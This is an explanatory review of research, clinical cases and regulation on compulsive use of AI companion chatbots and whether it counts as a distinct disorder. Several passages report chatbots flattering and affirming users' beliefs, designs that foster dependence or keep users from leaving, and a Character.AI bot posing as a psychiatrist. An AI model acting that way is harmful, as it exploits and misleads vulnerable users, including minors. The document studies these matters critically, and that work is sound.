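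That share is less than a hundredth of the first figure from the Chinese adolescents. The two figures measure different things, and OpenAI's is not the rate of a disorder. It is probably too low as a guide to companion users, because it covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who only want help with a spreadsheet. Suppose 4% of ChatGPT's users sought companionship, the same as the share of American adults who told Pew they had ever done so. If everyone in the 0.15% were among them, they would make up about 4% of that group. OpenAI also has an interest in a low number. One week of messages may not show that a user has failed two courses, and the estimate leaves out Replika and Character.AI.

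### What users describe on Reddit

Reddit, a discussion site where people post under pseudonyms, has given researchers much richer accounts than the questionnaires. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, collected posts and comments from 14 Reddit communities and analyzed 334 in which users reported addictive use. They identified three types of addiction:

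- **Escapist roleplay** (125 entries): the user becomes absorbed in stories and fictional characters and comes to prefer them to real life.
- **Pseudosocial companion** (86 entries): the user treats the chatbot as a close friend or a partner, as Owen does.
- **Epistemic rabbit hole** (13 entries): the user gets caught in endless questions and answers.

Roleplay was the most common type, which suggests that a disorder defined only by romantic attachment would miss many of the people who say they are addicted. Epistemic rabbit holes, which are not companion use, were rare. The other 110 entries had no clear type.

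Shen and colleagues think the common thread is that a chatbot works like a genie, giving users exactly what they want for very little effort. For some users, it reinforced an existing habit. In 22 of the roleplay entries, users described maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasizing so excessive that it disrupts daily life. One said Character.AI had made this long-standing problem far more intense.

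Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. The most common was salience, the chatbot's dominance of the user's thoughts, which appeared in 55% of those 197. Conflict with other parts of life appeared in 32%, relapse in 23%, withdrawal in 19% and mood modification in 14%. Shen and colleagues' list of symptoms does not include tolerance, the remaining part of the six-component model.

Conflict and relapse matter most for an ICD-11 diagnosis, but only a minority of these self-described addicts reported either one. They may have left symptoms out of a short post, but the results do not show that most would qualify for a diagnosis. Some accounts are severe, though. One user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and felt chest pain when doing anything else.

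According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), some users cut down by turning to writing, gaming, drawing or other hobbies. Users who had become emotionally attached said that building relationships with real people helped most. This suggests that treatment might have to differ by type of compulsive use, but the only evidence here is users' own judgments of what worked.

Teenagers' accounts are similar. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, studied 318 posts from a Character.AI community by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Some posters had skipped classes or meals to stay on the app. One reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, almost 13 hours a day.

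In 60 of the 318 posts (19%), the teenager was frustrated at being unable to stop or cut down. In 40 (13%), the chatbot came before everything else, including school and friends. Only 15 (5%) described quitting and then going back. Namvarpour and colleagues found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", so these shares would be lower among ordinary teenage users.

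Their results also show that withdrawal is hard to recognize in a post. The largest group of posts classed as withdrawal, 22 in all, came from teenagers upset about changes to the site. Some mourned a character that had disappeared, and one cried because a favorite bot was down. These reactions may show dependence, but people also get upset when a television series they love is canceled.

Vasiliu describes a 2024 thesis by Allen on how users reacted on Reddit when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature. They expressed grief, anger and distress that resembled withdrawal. Many had turned to Replika because of loneliness or trauma. But people also grieve when a human partner leaves, and we don't call that withdrawal.

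Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) conducted a much larger study, *Frictionless Love*. They gathered 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions between a person and a companion. They also used the model to classify the companion's role and any signs of addiction the user showed. The companion acted as a friend in 36% of the interactions and as a romantic partner in 31%.

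The signs of addiction varied with the companion's role. Romantic partners were often associated with mood modification (38% of their interactions). Disruption to the user's life was more frequent with companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%), which give advice and try to protect the user. If that is right, companions that seem practical may do as much damage as romantic ones.

But the model classified some fairly ordinary feelings as signs of addiction. One user blushed and was distracted at work after sending an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito. Agarwal and colleagues count this as both mood modification and salience, although the same could happen to anyone in a new relationship. The model's labels for addiction signs were 80% accurate when checked against those of human raters in a small sample. Agarwal and colleagues note that the signs are inferences from posts,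 not diagnoses.

All three studies show what compulsive use can look like, but not how common it is. People who are content with their companions have little reason to write about addiction, and most users never post. Because the studies draw on some of the same communities, they may include some of the same posts.

### Distress as a cause or an effect

Lonely, depressed or anxious people tend to score higher on measures of chatbot dependence. That could mean that chatbots make people unhappy, that unhappy people turn to chatbots, or both.

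Huang and colleagues' survey is one of the few useful studies because it questioned the same adolescents twice. Those with more anxiety and depression in the first survey were more dependent on AI in the second, but greater dependence at first did not predict worse mental health later. The wish to escape bad feelings and the wish for social contact explained the link, while using AI for entertainment or as a tool did not. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* (2026) also identifies escape and social motives as crucial to AI dependence.

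*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* (2026) found that adolescents who had experienced more emotional abuse were also more emotionally dependent on AI. They may have wanted a conversation partner who would not hurt them, but the researchers questioned them only once and did not measure their reasons for using AI.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 people to type or speak to ChatGPT, and also varied whether the conversations were personal. According to Vasiliu, voice conversations at first seemed to reduce loneliness, but the benefit faded. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, relied on it more emotionally and spent less time with other people.

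The finding about heavy use is weaker than it sounds because the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot. Participants who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk to it more. The four-week trial was also too short to identify a disorder whose symptoms would normally have to last 12 months. The trial is better evidence about how design affects ordinary users than about people like Owen.

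### A patient with five virtual lovers

Lin's *ChatGPT Addiction* (2024), a case report in a Taiwanese psychiatric journal, comes closest to a clinical description of compulsive companion use and proposes that the behavior may be a new phenomenon. According to Vasiliu's account of the case, the patient was a 50-year-old man with a history of depression and no previous addictions. He had ChatGPT play a woman modeled on an idol he admired and kept adding to her personality, until he had five virtual lovers based on the same idol.

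The man spent about two hours a day with his five AI lovers. He ruminated about the idol and was under considerable stress, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two characters who behaved like caring sisters, and to keep love out of the conversations. He improved gradually over the next ten days.

The case shows that this problem can bring a patient to a psychiatrist and cause real harm. It is less clear that he was addicted in the ICD-11's sense. His sleep and work were impaired, but Vasiliu mentions no failed attempts to stop, and he changed the habit within days while still using the chatbot. His history of depression could also explain some of his symptoms. With one patient and no comparison, there is no way to tell whether the new characters helped or he would have recovered anyway.

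Vasiliu found no evidence-based treatment for problematic chatbot use. Therapists can borrow methods such as cognitive-behavioral therapy from other behavioral addictions, but that is an extrapolation.

### How the evidence measures up

The table below rates the evidence on companion use against the DSM's eleven validators and the three tests that Brand and colleagues proposed for the ICD-11's residual code. "Strong" means that several well-designed studies, including studies of patients, agree. "Weak" means that some relevant data exist, but mostly from self-reports or a single study. "Absent" means that there is no usable evidence. Nothing rates as strong, and four of the six high-priority validators have no usable evidence.

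| Validator or test | Evidence | What there is |
|---|---|---|
| Family aggregation (high priority) | Absent | No family or twin studies |
| Social, demographic and cultural factors | Weak | Several studies link higher scores to being young and male, but others find no difference between men and women |
| Environmental risk factors | Weak | One-time surveys link dependence to emotional abuse and to parents who ignore their children for their phones |
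| Earlier psychiatric history | Weak | Anxiety and depression came before AI dependence in one two-wave study |
| Thinking, emotion, temperament and personality | Weak | Many surveys link dependence to loneliness, social anxiety or low self-esteem |
| Biological markers (high priority) | Absent | An MIT brain-activity study tested essay writing with ChatGPT, not companion use |
| Other disorders that occur alongside it | Weak | Questionnaires on depression and anxiety, but few diagnoses |
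| Functional impairment (high priority) | Weak | Reddit posts, self-reports and one patient |
| Diagnostic stability (high priority) | Absent | No agreed criteria, so no diagnosis to repeat |
| Course of the illness (high priority) | Weak | Two surveys a semester apart, and users' accounts of relapse |
| Response to treatment (high priority) | Absent | One patient who improved, with no comparison |
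| Brand's test of clinical relevance | Weak | Many reports of harm, but no group studies of people seeking treatment |
| Brand's test of theoretical fit | Weak | Many studies apply addiction theory, but few compare it with alternatives |
| Brand's test of mechanism | Absent | No experiments on craving or self-control in companion users |

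## Is compulsive companion use a disorder of its own?

A student like Owen, who has failed two courses and keeps reopening his account, clearly has a problem, but researchers disagree about what kind. Some call it a behavioral addiction. Others see it as a symptom of loneliness, depression or social anxiety, or as a disturbance of attachment that addiction criteria describe badly. Skeptics suspect that psychologists are treating heavy use of a new technology as an illness.

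The answer affects whether compulsive use can be recognized as a disorder. A new DSM diagnosis has to describe a real condition that doesn't overlap too much with existing ones. Compulsive use could be listed if it is an addiction or a disturbance of attachment, but if it is a symptom of depression, it could at most get a code in the chapter for problems that are not disorders.

### The case for an addiction

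The argument has three premises. People can become addicted to an activity without taking a drug. Companion chatbots reward people in much the same way as addictive activities do. Some users lose control of their use and continue even though it harms them.

Both manuals already list gambling disorder as an addiction, so they allow for addiction to an activity. As evidence that chatbots are rewarding, Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, point to their constant availability, quick personal feedback and low risk of rejection. In the Reddit posts they studied, Shen and colleagues found the two kinds of reinforcement that addiction theory describes. Some users went back for pleasure, such as talking to a character they admired, and others for relief from loneliness or stress.

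It is less clear what would make chatbots especially hard to put down. Vasiliu contrasts chatbots, which always answer immediately, with social media, where feedback is unpredictable. But Vasiliu also reports a hypothesis that chatbots hook people because users cannot fully predict the answers. Both could be true, since users can be sure of getting a reply without knowing what it will say. But if either certainty or uncertainty can explain compulsion, we learn little from the explanation until someone tests it on companion users.

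The premise about control and harm rests mainly on users' self-reports, yet some researchers treat the conclusion as established. According to *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* (2026), AI addiction is "widely regarded as an emerging subtype of behavioral addiction" and extends internet addiction to systems that converse with users. The premises support a weaker claim, that companion use could become an addiction and that some users report signs of one.

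### The "AIholic" objection

The best-known critics are Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, who wrote *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025). They argue that a behavior should be called addictive only with convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment. They thought research on ChatGPT and other conversational bots had not produced such robust evidence, so the term "ChatGPT addiction" was premature.

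They also objected to the way researchers had measured it. By then there were at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. If researchers ask keen users about tolerance and withdrawal and then call the high scorers addicted, they will find addicts in almost any group, but they won't have shown that the criteria were right. Vasiliu calls this risk "conceptual tautology". Dagnino and colleagues similarly conclude that most of the scales they reviewed assume problematic AI use has the same structure as gambling, gaming or social media use.

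Research on social media gives the objection some support. In *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025) examined two social media scales, including the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale. Researchers have since adapted the Bergen scale to AI, and four of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed used it. People could therefore raise their AI addiction score with answers about salience and tolerance that do not indicate a problem even with social media, for which the scale was designed. According to *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026), recent evidence also casts doubt on adding all the answers into a single score.

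Ciudad-Fernández and his co-authors also argue that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, especially when people adopted them suddenly. They fear that a hasty label would lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of tools that benefit many people. They don't reject the idea of behavioral addiction in general, and one of them, Billieux, co-wrote the 2018 letter that supporters of gaming disorder cite.

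Bursa's *Study* (2025), a newspaper article, overstates the paper by saying the team "categorically refutes" the idea that people can become addicted to AI. The team argued that the evidence was missing, so someone might still find it. The argument from moral panics has a similar limit. Adults worried about arcade games in 1978, some of them excessively, but WHO still listed gaming disorder 40 years later.

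### Does the objection hold for companions?

The criticism of the scales applies fully to companions, because researchers have mostly studied companion users with the same borrowed criteria. It also applies to studies without questionnaires. When Agarwal and colleagues told a language model how to find signs of addiction in Reddit posts, they labeled one sign "Dependency (Attachment to Chatbot)" but defined it as tolerance, the need for more and more interaction to get the same effect. Someone who has talked to the same character for half an hour a day for three years may be very attached and show no tolerance.

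The worry about condemning a useful tool applies less to companions. A student who asks ChatGPT about everything may be working efficiently, and Dagnino and colleagues compare such reliance to using a calculator or a search engine, but Owen's nightly conversations with his companion save him no time. Still, Treuer and Incze cite research which found that companions can reduce loneliness, partly because users experience them as attentive.

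The critics wrote about impairment in March 2025, before most of the research on companions existed. Shen and colleagues, writing partly in reply, found that some Reddit users reported conflict, which the paper defines as interference with other tasks that impairs normal functioning. One user spent the whole day entering prompts and reading about invented characters, neglecting schoolwork. Shen and colleagues also argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed does harm, just as overdiagnosis does.

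These accounts make it hard to argue that nobody suffers negative consequences. They are not the robust evidence the critics asked for, because no clinician examined the users and a post can't show whether the chatbot or something else caused the failing grades. Later researchers have been careful about this. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026) includes loss of control, relapse and conflict in its definition of dependence, but warns against treating its measure as a diagnosis or an estimate of prevalence.

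The objection therefore still shows that research has not established a disorder, but it is now a much weaker reason to doubt that some people need help.

### Is it a symptom of something else?

Compensatory internet use theory instead holds that people who lack friends or confidence use the internet more, sometimes to excess, because it meets some of the needs that their offline lives do not. On this view, excessive use is a response to a bad situation, and Owen's clinician should first ask what he is missing.

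Yao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use*, applied the theory to 563 chatbot users. Those with lower self-esteem reported more problematic use. Social anxiety and the wish to escape from reality accounted for part of the link, as the theory predicts. So did "flow", an enjoyable, complete absorption in an activity, which the theory leaves out. People may start using a chatbot because they are unhappy and continue because they like it. The survey cannot show whether low self-esteem or problematic use came first, but in Huang and colleagues' study of adolescents, distress preceded dependence.

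If people use companions to make up for missing relationships, then forming new relationships should help them stop. In Shen and colleagues' data, all four emotionally attached users who rated this strategy found it helpful, but none of the three roleplayers who rated it did. Seven posts are weak evidence, but they suggest that compensation for loneliness explains some kinds of compulsive use better than others.

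A problem's origin does not settle whether it has become a disorder. Many people start drinking to calm their anxiety, and doctors still diagnose some of them with alcohol dependence. A habit that began as comfort can continue after the original distress has gone, or make the distress worse.

Researchers could test whether compulsive companion use is separate from depression with the method they used for prolonged grief, which is to treat the depression and see whether the other symptoms persist. If depressed users regained control of their companion use once their depression lifted, a separate diagnosis would be hard to justify, but the case for one would be much stronger if they did not. Nobody has run such a trial, and the same question about gaming is still open decades after the first case reports.

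### Is it a disturbance of attachment?

Dagnino and colleagues think that addiction criteria miss what is new about chatbots. Unlike a gambling machine, a chatbot adapts to the user's feelings and appears to understand them. They draw on attachment theory, which holds that people seek out trusted figures when they feel vulnerable. A companion that is always available and never judges can become a "safe haven", particularly for someone whose earlier relationships were insecure. On this view, the problem is closer to a bad relationship than to a drug habit. Questions about tolerance and withdrawal would not reveal that a user had come to prefer the chatbot to people.

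*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026) turns this idea into a testable proposal, "AI attachment dysregulation". The term means repeated difficulty adjusting one's engagement with an AI that one experiences as a continuing social partner, together with persistent distress or functional impairment. Lakhan would separately measure how strong the attachment is, how flexibly the person can pause or adapt, and what the consequences are.

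Strong attachment is not by itself a sign of illness. Lakhan cites five studies with 1,259 participants in which attachment to AI was linked to social anxiety, but also to positive feelings and life satisfaction. Loneliness was linked only to using AI as a substitute for human contact.

Lakhan's proposal, unlike the addiction account, predicts that a person attached to a particular companion won't be satisfied with another chatbot that works equally well, while a person who depends on chatbots in general will be. Lakhan suggests testing this by comparing a familiar persona with an unfamiliar assistant of matching ability, speed and access to memory. Lakhan concedes that the new concept would have limited value if existing measures of dependence predicted people's later difficulties just as well.

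The complaint about addiction criteria applies mostly to the questionnaires and the DSM's gaming criteria. The ICD-11 leaves out tolerance and withdrawal, and its three features do not depend on why a person keeps going back. "Repeated difficulty adjusting engagement" with impairment is also close to impaired control with harm, so Owen would probably qualify under either definition. The choice between them might matter more for his treatment than for his diagnosis.

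The other reply is that a disorder of attachment would be a poor fit for the many users who have no single partner to be attached to. Several of the roleplayers, the largest group in Shen and colleagues' data, kept many conversations open at once, often with different versions of the same character.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an update changes the personality of Ruth's Replika character. She cries for a week, finds no comfort in the new version and begs the company to restore the old one. Lakhan describes research by De Freitas and colleagues on two real changes like this, Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023 and the arrival of GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. In 54,861 online posts and seven surveys, they found sadness, a sense of having lost a friend or partner, and attempts to get the earlier companion back.

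Observers have interpreted such reactions differently. *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025), a commentary in Psychiatric Times, described users who were angry at a new version of ChatGPT as "experiencing withdrawal". According to *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (2026), distress at the sudden loss of a digital support service may be an expected response, and also a matter of consumer protection.

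Ruth's reaction looks more like grief, because another chatbot does not relieve it. A questionnaire based on the six-component model would probably still score it as withdrawal. Under the ICD-11 she has no disorder, since distress at a loss is not impaired control. If she were still unable to work a year later, she would need help, but she would not qualify for a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder because nobody has died.

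A housebound man of 80 might talk to a chatbot for six hours a day because nobody visits. He would be giving up nothing for it, and it might be the best part of his day. Lakhan warns that such companionship may be especially valuable to people with limited mobility or support, and that clinicians should judge it against the alternatives a person can actually attain, a standard by which this man has no disorder.

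Impairment is as hard to judge in his case as the priority feature, because a man with so little to lose might show none even if he could not control his use. Alternatives are also sometimes less scarce than they look. One Reddit user in Shen and colleagues' study had gone years without kind human contact and felt loved by a chatbot, but later deleted the app, got back in touch with old friends and made new ones.

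The third person is a 30-year-old woman who has let her friendships lapse because she prefers her AI companion. She works, sleeps well and does not want to stop. The companion has clearly taken priority over other parts of her life, but nobody can say whether her control is impaired, because she has never tried to cut down. She meets the harm requirement only if losing friends she does not miss counts as damage.

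Lakhan does not consider a preference for AI enough to show a problem. Dagnino and colleagues want researchers to measure the preference, but they also define the problem by impairment, loss of control or distress. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) similarly reserves "dependence" for cases with impaired control or functional harm. That seems right, because a diagnosis for this woman would rest mostly on a view of how people ought to live. Contentment does not rule out a disorder, though. If she had lost her job because of the chatbot and not cared, the case for a diagnosis would be much stronger.

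### Delusions are a separate problem

Journalists often report compulsive use alongside "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions during long exchanges with a chatbot. A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite strong evidence against it. Owen cannot stop talking to his AI girlfriend, but he knows that she is software. Another person might be able to stop using a chatbot easily but come to believe, after a few weeks, that it is sending secret messages.

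Time notes that AI psychosis has no formal diagnosis, little data and no clear treatment protocols. But psychosis has long been in diagnostic manuals, so a clinician can diagnose and treat such a patient without a new category. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that Morrin and colleagues, who have written about AI and delusions, want clinicians to ask about AI use routinely. They also suggest that patients write themselves a calming message to read if they can no longer make sense of the world.

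Treuer and Incze argue that the two problems can be connected. Their patient was a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history, who began using a chatbot for emotional support about a year before she became ill. Her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, and she talked less to her husband. The chatbot's replies were so close to what she wished her husband would say that she decided he was secretly writing them. She then came to believe that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them. Her symptoms faded over several weeks with antipsychotic medication, better sleep, psychotherapy and less chatbot use.

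Treuer and Incze draw on this case and earlier research on psychosis to argue that three factors together may raise the risk of psychosis in a vulnerable person. Heavy use at night reduces sleep, and tired people are worse at revising their beliefs. Time with a chatbot replaces time with people who might contradict a strange idea. The chatbot also tends to affirm what the user says.

Each step is plausible, but the link to dependence rests on one woman who was also coping with an unhappy marriage, a toddler who was often ill and a return to a demanding job. Treuer and Incze acknowledge that causation may run the other way, because people in the early stages of psychosis may seek out chatbots. The case history mentions no failed attempts to stop, and someone who stayed up talking to a chatbot entirely by choice would lose just as much sleep. If the argument is correct, it supports something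 like the ICD-11's entry for hazardous gaming, not a separate disorder.

### Is it too early for a diagnosis?

In the commentary that described angry ChatGPT users as being in withdrawal, the psychiatrist Allen Frances nevertheless opposed any new diagnosis. Frances, who chaired the task force for the 1994 edition of the DSM, wrote the commentary for a weekly series he had announced in *Stay Updated on AI Chatbots With a New Series From Allen Frances* (2025). He thought it "far too early" to add chatbot addiction, or chatbot-induced psychosis, mania or eating disorders, to either manual, because chatbots had been widely available for only three years and there were very few systematic studies of their psychiatric effects.

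Frances compared AI companies to drug cartels with a better business model, thought chatbots were a bad idea as therapists or companions for anyone under 18, and called chatbot addiction an existential threat to humanity. He also wrote that chatbot dependence is "probably lifelong and difficult to cure". That claim is hard to reconcile with his own point about the lack of studies, and some Reddit users say they have quit.

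His caution about the manuals is better supported than his prognosis. A diagnosis based on the research available in 2025 would have relied largely on student surveys and borrowed criteria. In the meantime, he advised clinicians to ask about chatbots whenever a patient has new or worsening symptoms, and to look to other behavioral addictions for ideas on treatment.

Frances's reason for waiting will weaken as chatbots stay in use and studies accumulate, but his broader objection to adding diagnoses will not. In December 2025, according to Psychiatric Times (2025), he opposed developing a DSM-6 at all, arguing that new diagnoses had fueled overdiagnosis and diverted scarce resources from people with severe mental illness.

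## Who is acting on compulsive companion use while there is no diagnosis?

Frances advised psychiatrists to wait, but lawmakers, parents and companies have begun taking steps that don't require a diagnosis. China forbids companion services to induce addiction, more than a dozen American states have passed chatbot laws, and bereaved parents have sued the companies behind Character.AI and ChatGPT. Most of these steps protect children or people at risk of suicide, and few would do much for an adult who cannot stop using a companion.

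### China's rules on addiction

China has the most direct rules. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body added "addiction and dependence" on human-like AI products to the risks in its AI safety framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Five government agencies then issued binding rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026.

*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes China's rules for services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Such a service may not pander excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them that they are talking to AI and display a notice after every two hours of continuous use.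 A companion may not keep talking to keep a user who wants to leave. Minors may not have virtual partners or family members.

Companies therefore have to look for dependence, but the summary gives no criteria for recognizing it. A company could go by hours of use, but that would flag Ruth for her three-hour evenings even though she has no disorder. Someone will have to write a better test, and clinicians are the obvious people to ask, so the rules create some demand for a clinical definition.

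The rules may also produce evidence. A provider must submit a safety assessment before it launches a service, and another when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service and how old they are. Researchers have very little data of this kind, but they will benefit only if regulators share it.

The Chinese government seems to want a safer industry, not a new diagnosis. Its rules encourage companies to develop companions for the elderly. In Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), a law school dean predicts that the rules will move companies away from "excessive user engagement". The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service.

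### American state laws

American states considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. Most of the bills require similar measures, such as regular reminders that the chatbot is not human and a plan for responding to users who mention suicide.

Many states copied California's law, which began as an attempt to deal with addiction. Its sponsor, Steve Padilla, wrote that experts considered companion chatbots "uniquely addictive". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) describes the July 2025 version, which would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, and from encouraging people to use them more. Neither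 requirement is in the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which does not mention addiction or dependence. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after legislators made changes the industry had asked for.

California's final law requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also suggest a break at least every three hours to users they know to be minors. From July 2027 they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the figures. They must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Legislators could not have required such methods for compulsive use, because researchers have not checked any of the scales for it against clinical diagnoses, so the state will publish no figures on it.

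New York's 2025 law, New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), similarly requires companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis line. A later bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), goes much further for minors. It would stop companions from claiming a personal relationship with a minor, flattering the minor, or using personal matters the minor had mentioned more than twelve hours earlier. These limits would make it harder for children to become attached to companions, without anyone having to decide which children were addicted.

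Virginia came closest to making companies look for compulsive use. Senate Bill 796 would require any company with at least 500,000 monthly users to identify users who are becoming emotionally dependent and reduce the risk to them. Legislators sent the bill to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study. The commission recommended new legislation in August 2026, but its list of options leaves out the duty to detect dependence. The commission favors product changes for all users, including a break reminder every two hours, a summary of time spent, and less flattery by default.

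JCOTS also argued against waiting for more research, even though it found little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population. It pointed to social media, where researchers still disagree about the effects on mental health and companies' voluntary promises have largely failed.

Owen, who is 20 and talks to his AI girlfriend for about two hours a night, would notice little of this even if every rule covered the general assistant he uses.

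| Rule | Status | What it would do for Owen |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules | In force since July 2026 | If the company judged him dependent, remind him that his girlfriend is AI and show a notice after two hours, about when he stops anyway |
| California's SB 243 | Signed in October 2025 | Refer him to a crisis line if he mentioned suicide, but suggest no breaks, because he is an adult |
| New York's companion law | Passed in 2025 | Refer him to a crisis line if he mentioned suicide |
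| Virginia's SB 796 | Sent for study in 2026 | Make the company notice his dependence and try to reduce the risk |

None of the four deals with his main difficulty, which is that he deletes his account and opens a new one within a week.

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. One proposal, the SAFE BOTs Act, would have the federal health department run a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. A study that long could show how compulsive use changes over time, if the researchers asked about it. The bill would also stop states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers.

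### Lawsuits

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 at 14 after an intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI, as SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) recounts. Garcia sued the company, which agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that it had designed the chatbot to foster psychological dependence.

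Such cases involve dependence, but the parents have to argue that the product was dangerous and that its defective design contributed to their son's death. They do not have to show that he had a recognized disorder.

Kentucky made addiction a more explicit part of its January 2026 suit against Character.AI. According to JCOTS's summary, the state accuses the company of using "deceptive, addictive design loops" to hook minors. Pennsylvania has instead sued over a Character.AI chatbot that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry, and Florida has sued OpenAI, alleging that it led people to believe ChatGPT had clinical expertise.

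Plaintiffs' lawyers can win claims about addictive design without a diagnosis. JCOTS cites a California lawsuit in which Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design, although neither manual lists an addiction to social media. A listing would still help plaintiffs in court, because without one the defense can tell a jury that no manual recognizes the condition.

Lawsuits can also make internal documents public, as they have with social media companies. Researchers could learn from those documents how long people use companions and what the companies know about users who try to leave. A case that settles before trial, as Garcia's did, usually reveals less.

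### Professional and research bodies

In an American Psychological Association survey cited by JCOTS, 35% of psychologists had patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional. That figure does not measure how many patients could not stop using one. The association also recommends special safeguards for adolescents, but warns that age is an unreliable guide to maturity.

Its members can supply evidence for a new disorder, but only the American Psychiatric Association can add one to the DSM.

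On January 29, 2026, more than 30 specialists met online for a WHO workshop, run by a Dutch university center, on the wider subject of generative AI and mental health. According to SmarterArticles, they recommended that governments, health systems and industry treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, whether or not a product is meant for mental health. They also called for tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence.

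WHO's work on gaming disorder also began with expert meetings, but those contributed to an ICD revision that was already under way. The 2026 workshop produced advice on policy and safety, and someone would still have to turn the concern raised there about dependence into a proposal for the ICD.

The AI Psychological Research Coalition is better placed to produce evidence. It held its first conference on October 19 and 20, 2026, at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended, according to Chatterjee's NPR report, *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (2026). The coalition's own announcement, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026), presents the outcome as a joint plan for research and policy.

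SmarterArticles lists seven areas where participants agreed research is urgent. One is overreliance and dependency, including "addictive-like" use. Another is attachment and relationships, so the agenda allows for both main accounts of compulsive use. Participants also planned shared research infrastructure, coordinated funding and a literature review that they will keep up to date.

One of the organizers, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, had surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one state. Roughly two to four children in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. Researchers could follow these children to see which of them lose control of their use, since the preference alone is not a disorder.

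Several of the coalition's backers are campaigning organizations, which could cause it trouble later. It presents its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy", and a speaker from one partner organization told the conference, "We are in a public health emergency." Such language may attract money, but it gives skeptics a reason to suspect another moral panic. The coalition's studies would be more persuasive if researchers registered their analysis plans in advance and shared their data, which few researchers did when studying gaming.

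In November 2026 another group of researchers called for all "problematic internet use" to be treated as a global health concern, according to The Irish Times' *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (2026). The newspaper's examples were pornography, online shopping and "cyberchondria" (anxious searching for information about illness). Euronews' *Chronically online?* (2026) adds that the researchers wanted stricter regulation of features designed to keep people online.

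A broad category like this might cover Owen without much research on companions specifically. But the experts behind both manuals first considered internet use in general and then settled on gaming, so companion use would probably need its own evidence to qualify.

### Self-help groups

People who want to stop can look for help without a diagnosis. Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous, a twelve-step fellowship, has a questionnaire that people can use to judge whether they have a problem, much like the 20 questions of Gamblers Anonymous.

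Questions written by people who have tried to quit may describe loss of control better than a scale adapted from smartphone research. They are less useful for estimating how common the problem is, because the people who answer them usually already suspect they are addicted. The fellowship could best help get compulsive use listed as a disorder by putting willing members in touch with researchers, who have studied hardly any companion users seeking treatment.

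### Companies

AI companies could do more than any of these groups, because they design the companions and hold the usage records. So far they have concentrated on minors. JCOTS reports that Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025. Google has barred its chatbot from acting as a companion to minors, and OpenAI tries to predict which users are under 18 and gives them a restricted version. Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, still considers the major chatbots a high or unacceptable risk.

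Companies can search their own records for the problem, as OpenAI did when it estimated how many users show heightened attachment. Outside researchers seldom have access to such records. For one 2026 study that JCOTS describes, researchers analyzed more than 390,000 messages and identified "addictive engagement spirals," but the messages came from only 19 people, all of whom said chatbots had seriously harmed them. Without messages from people who came to no harm, the researchers could not show how common such spirals are.

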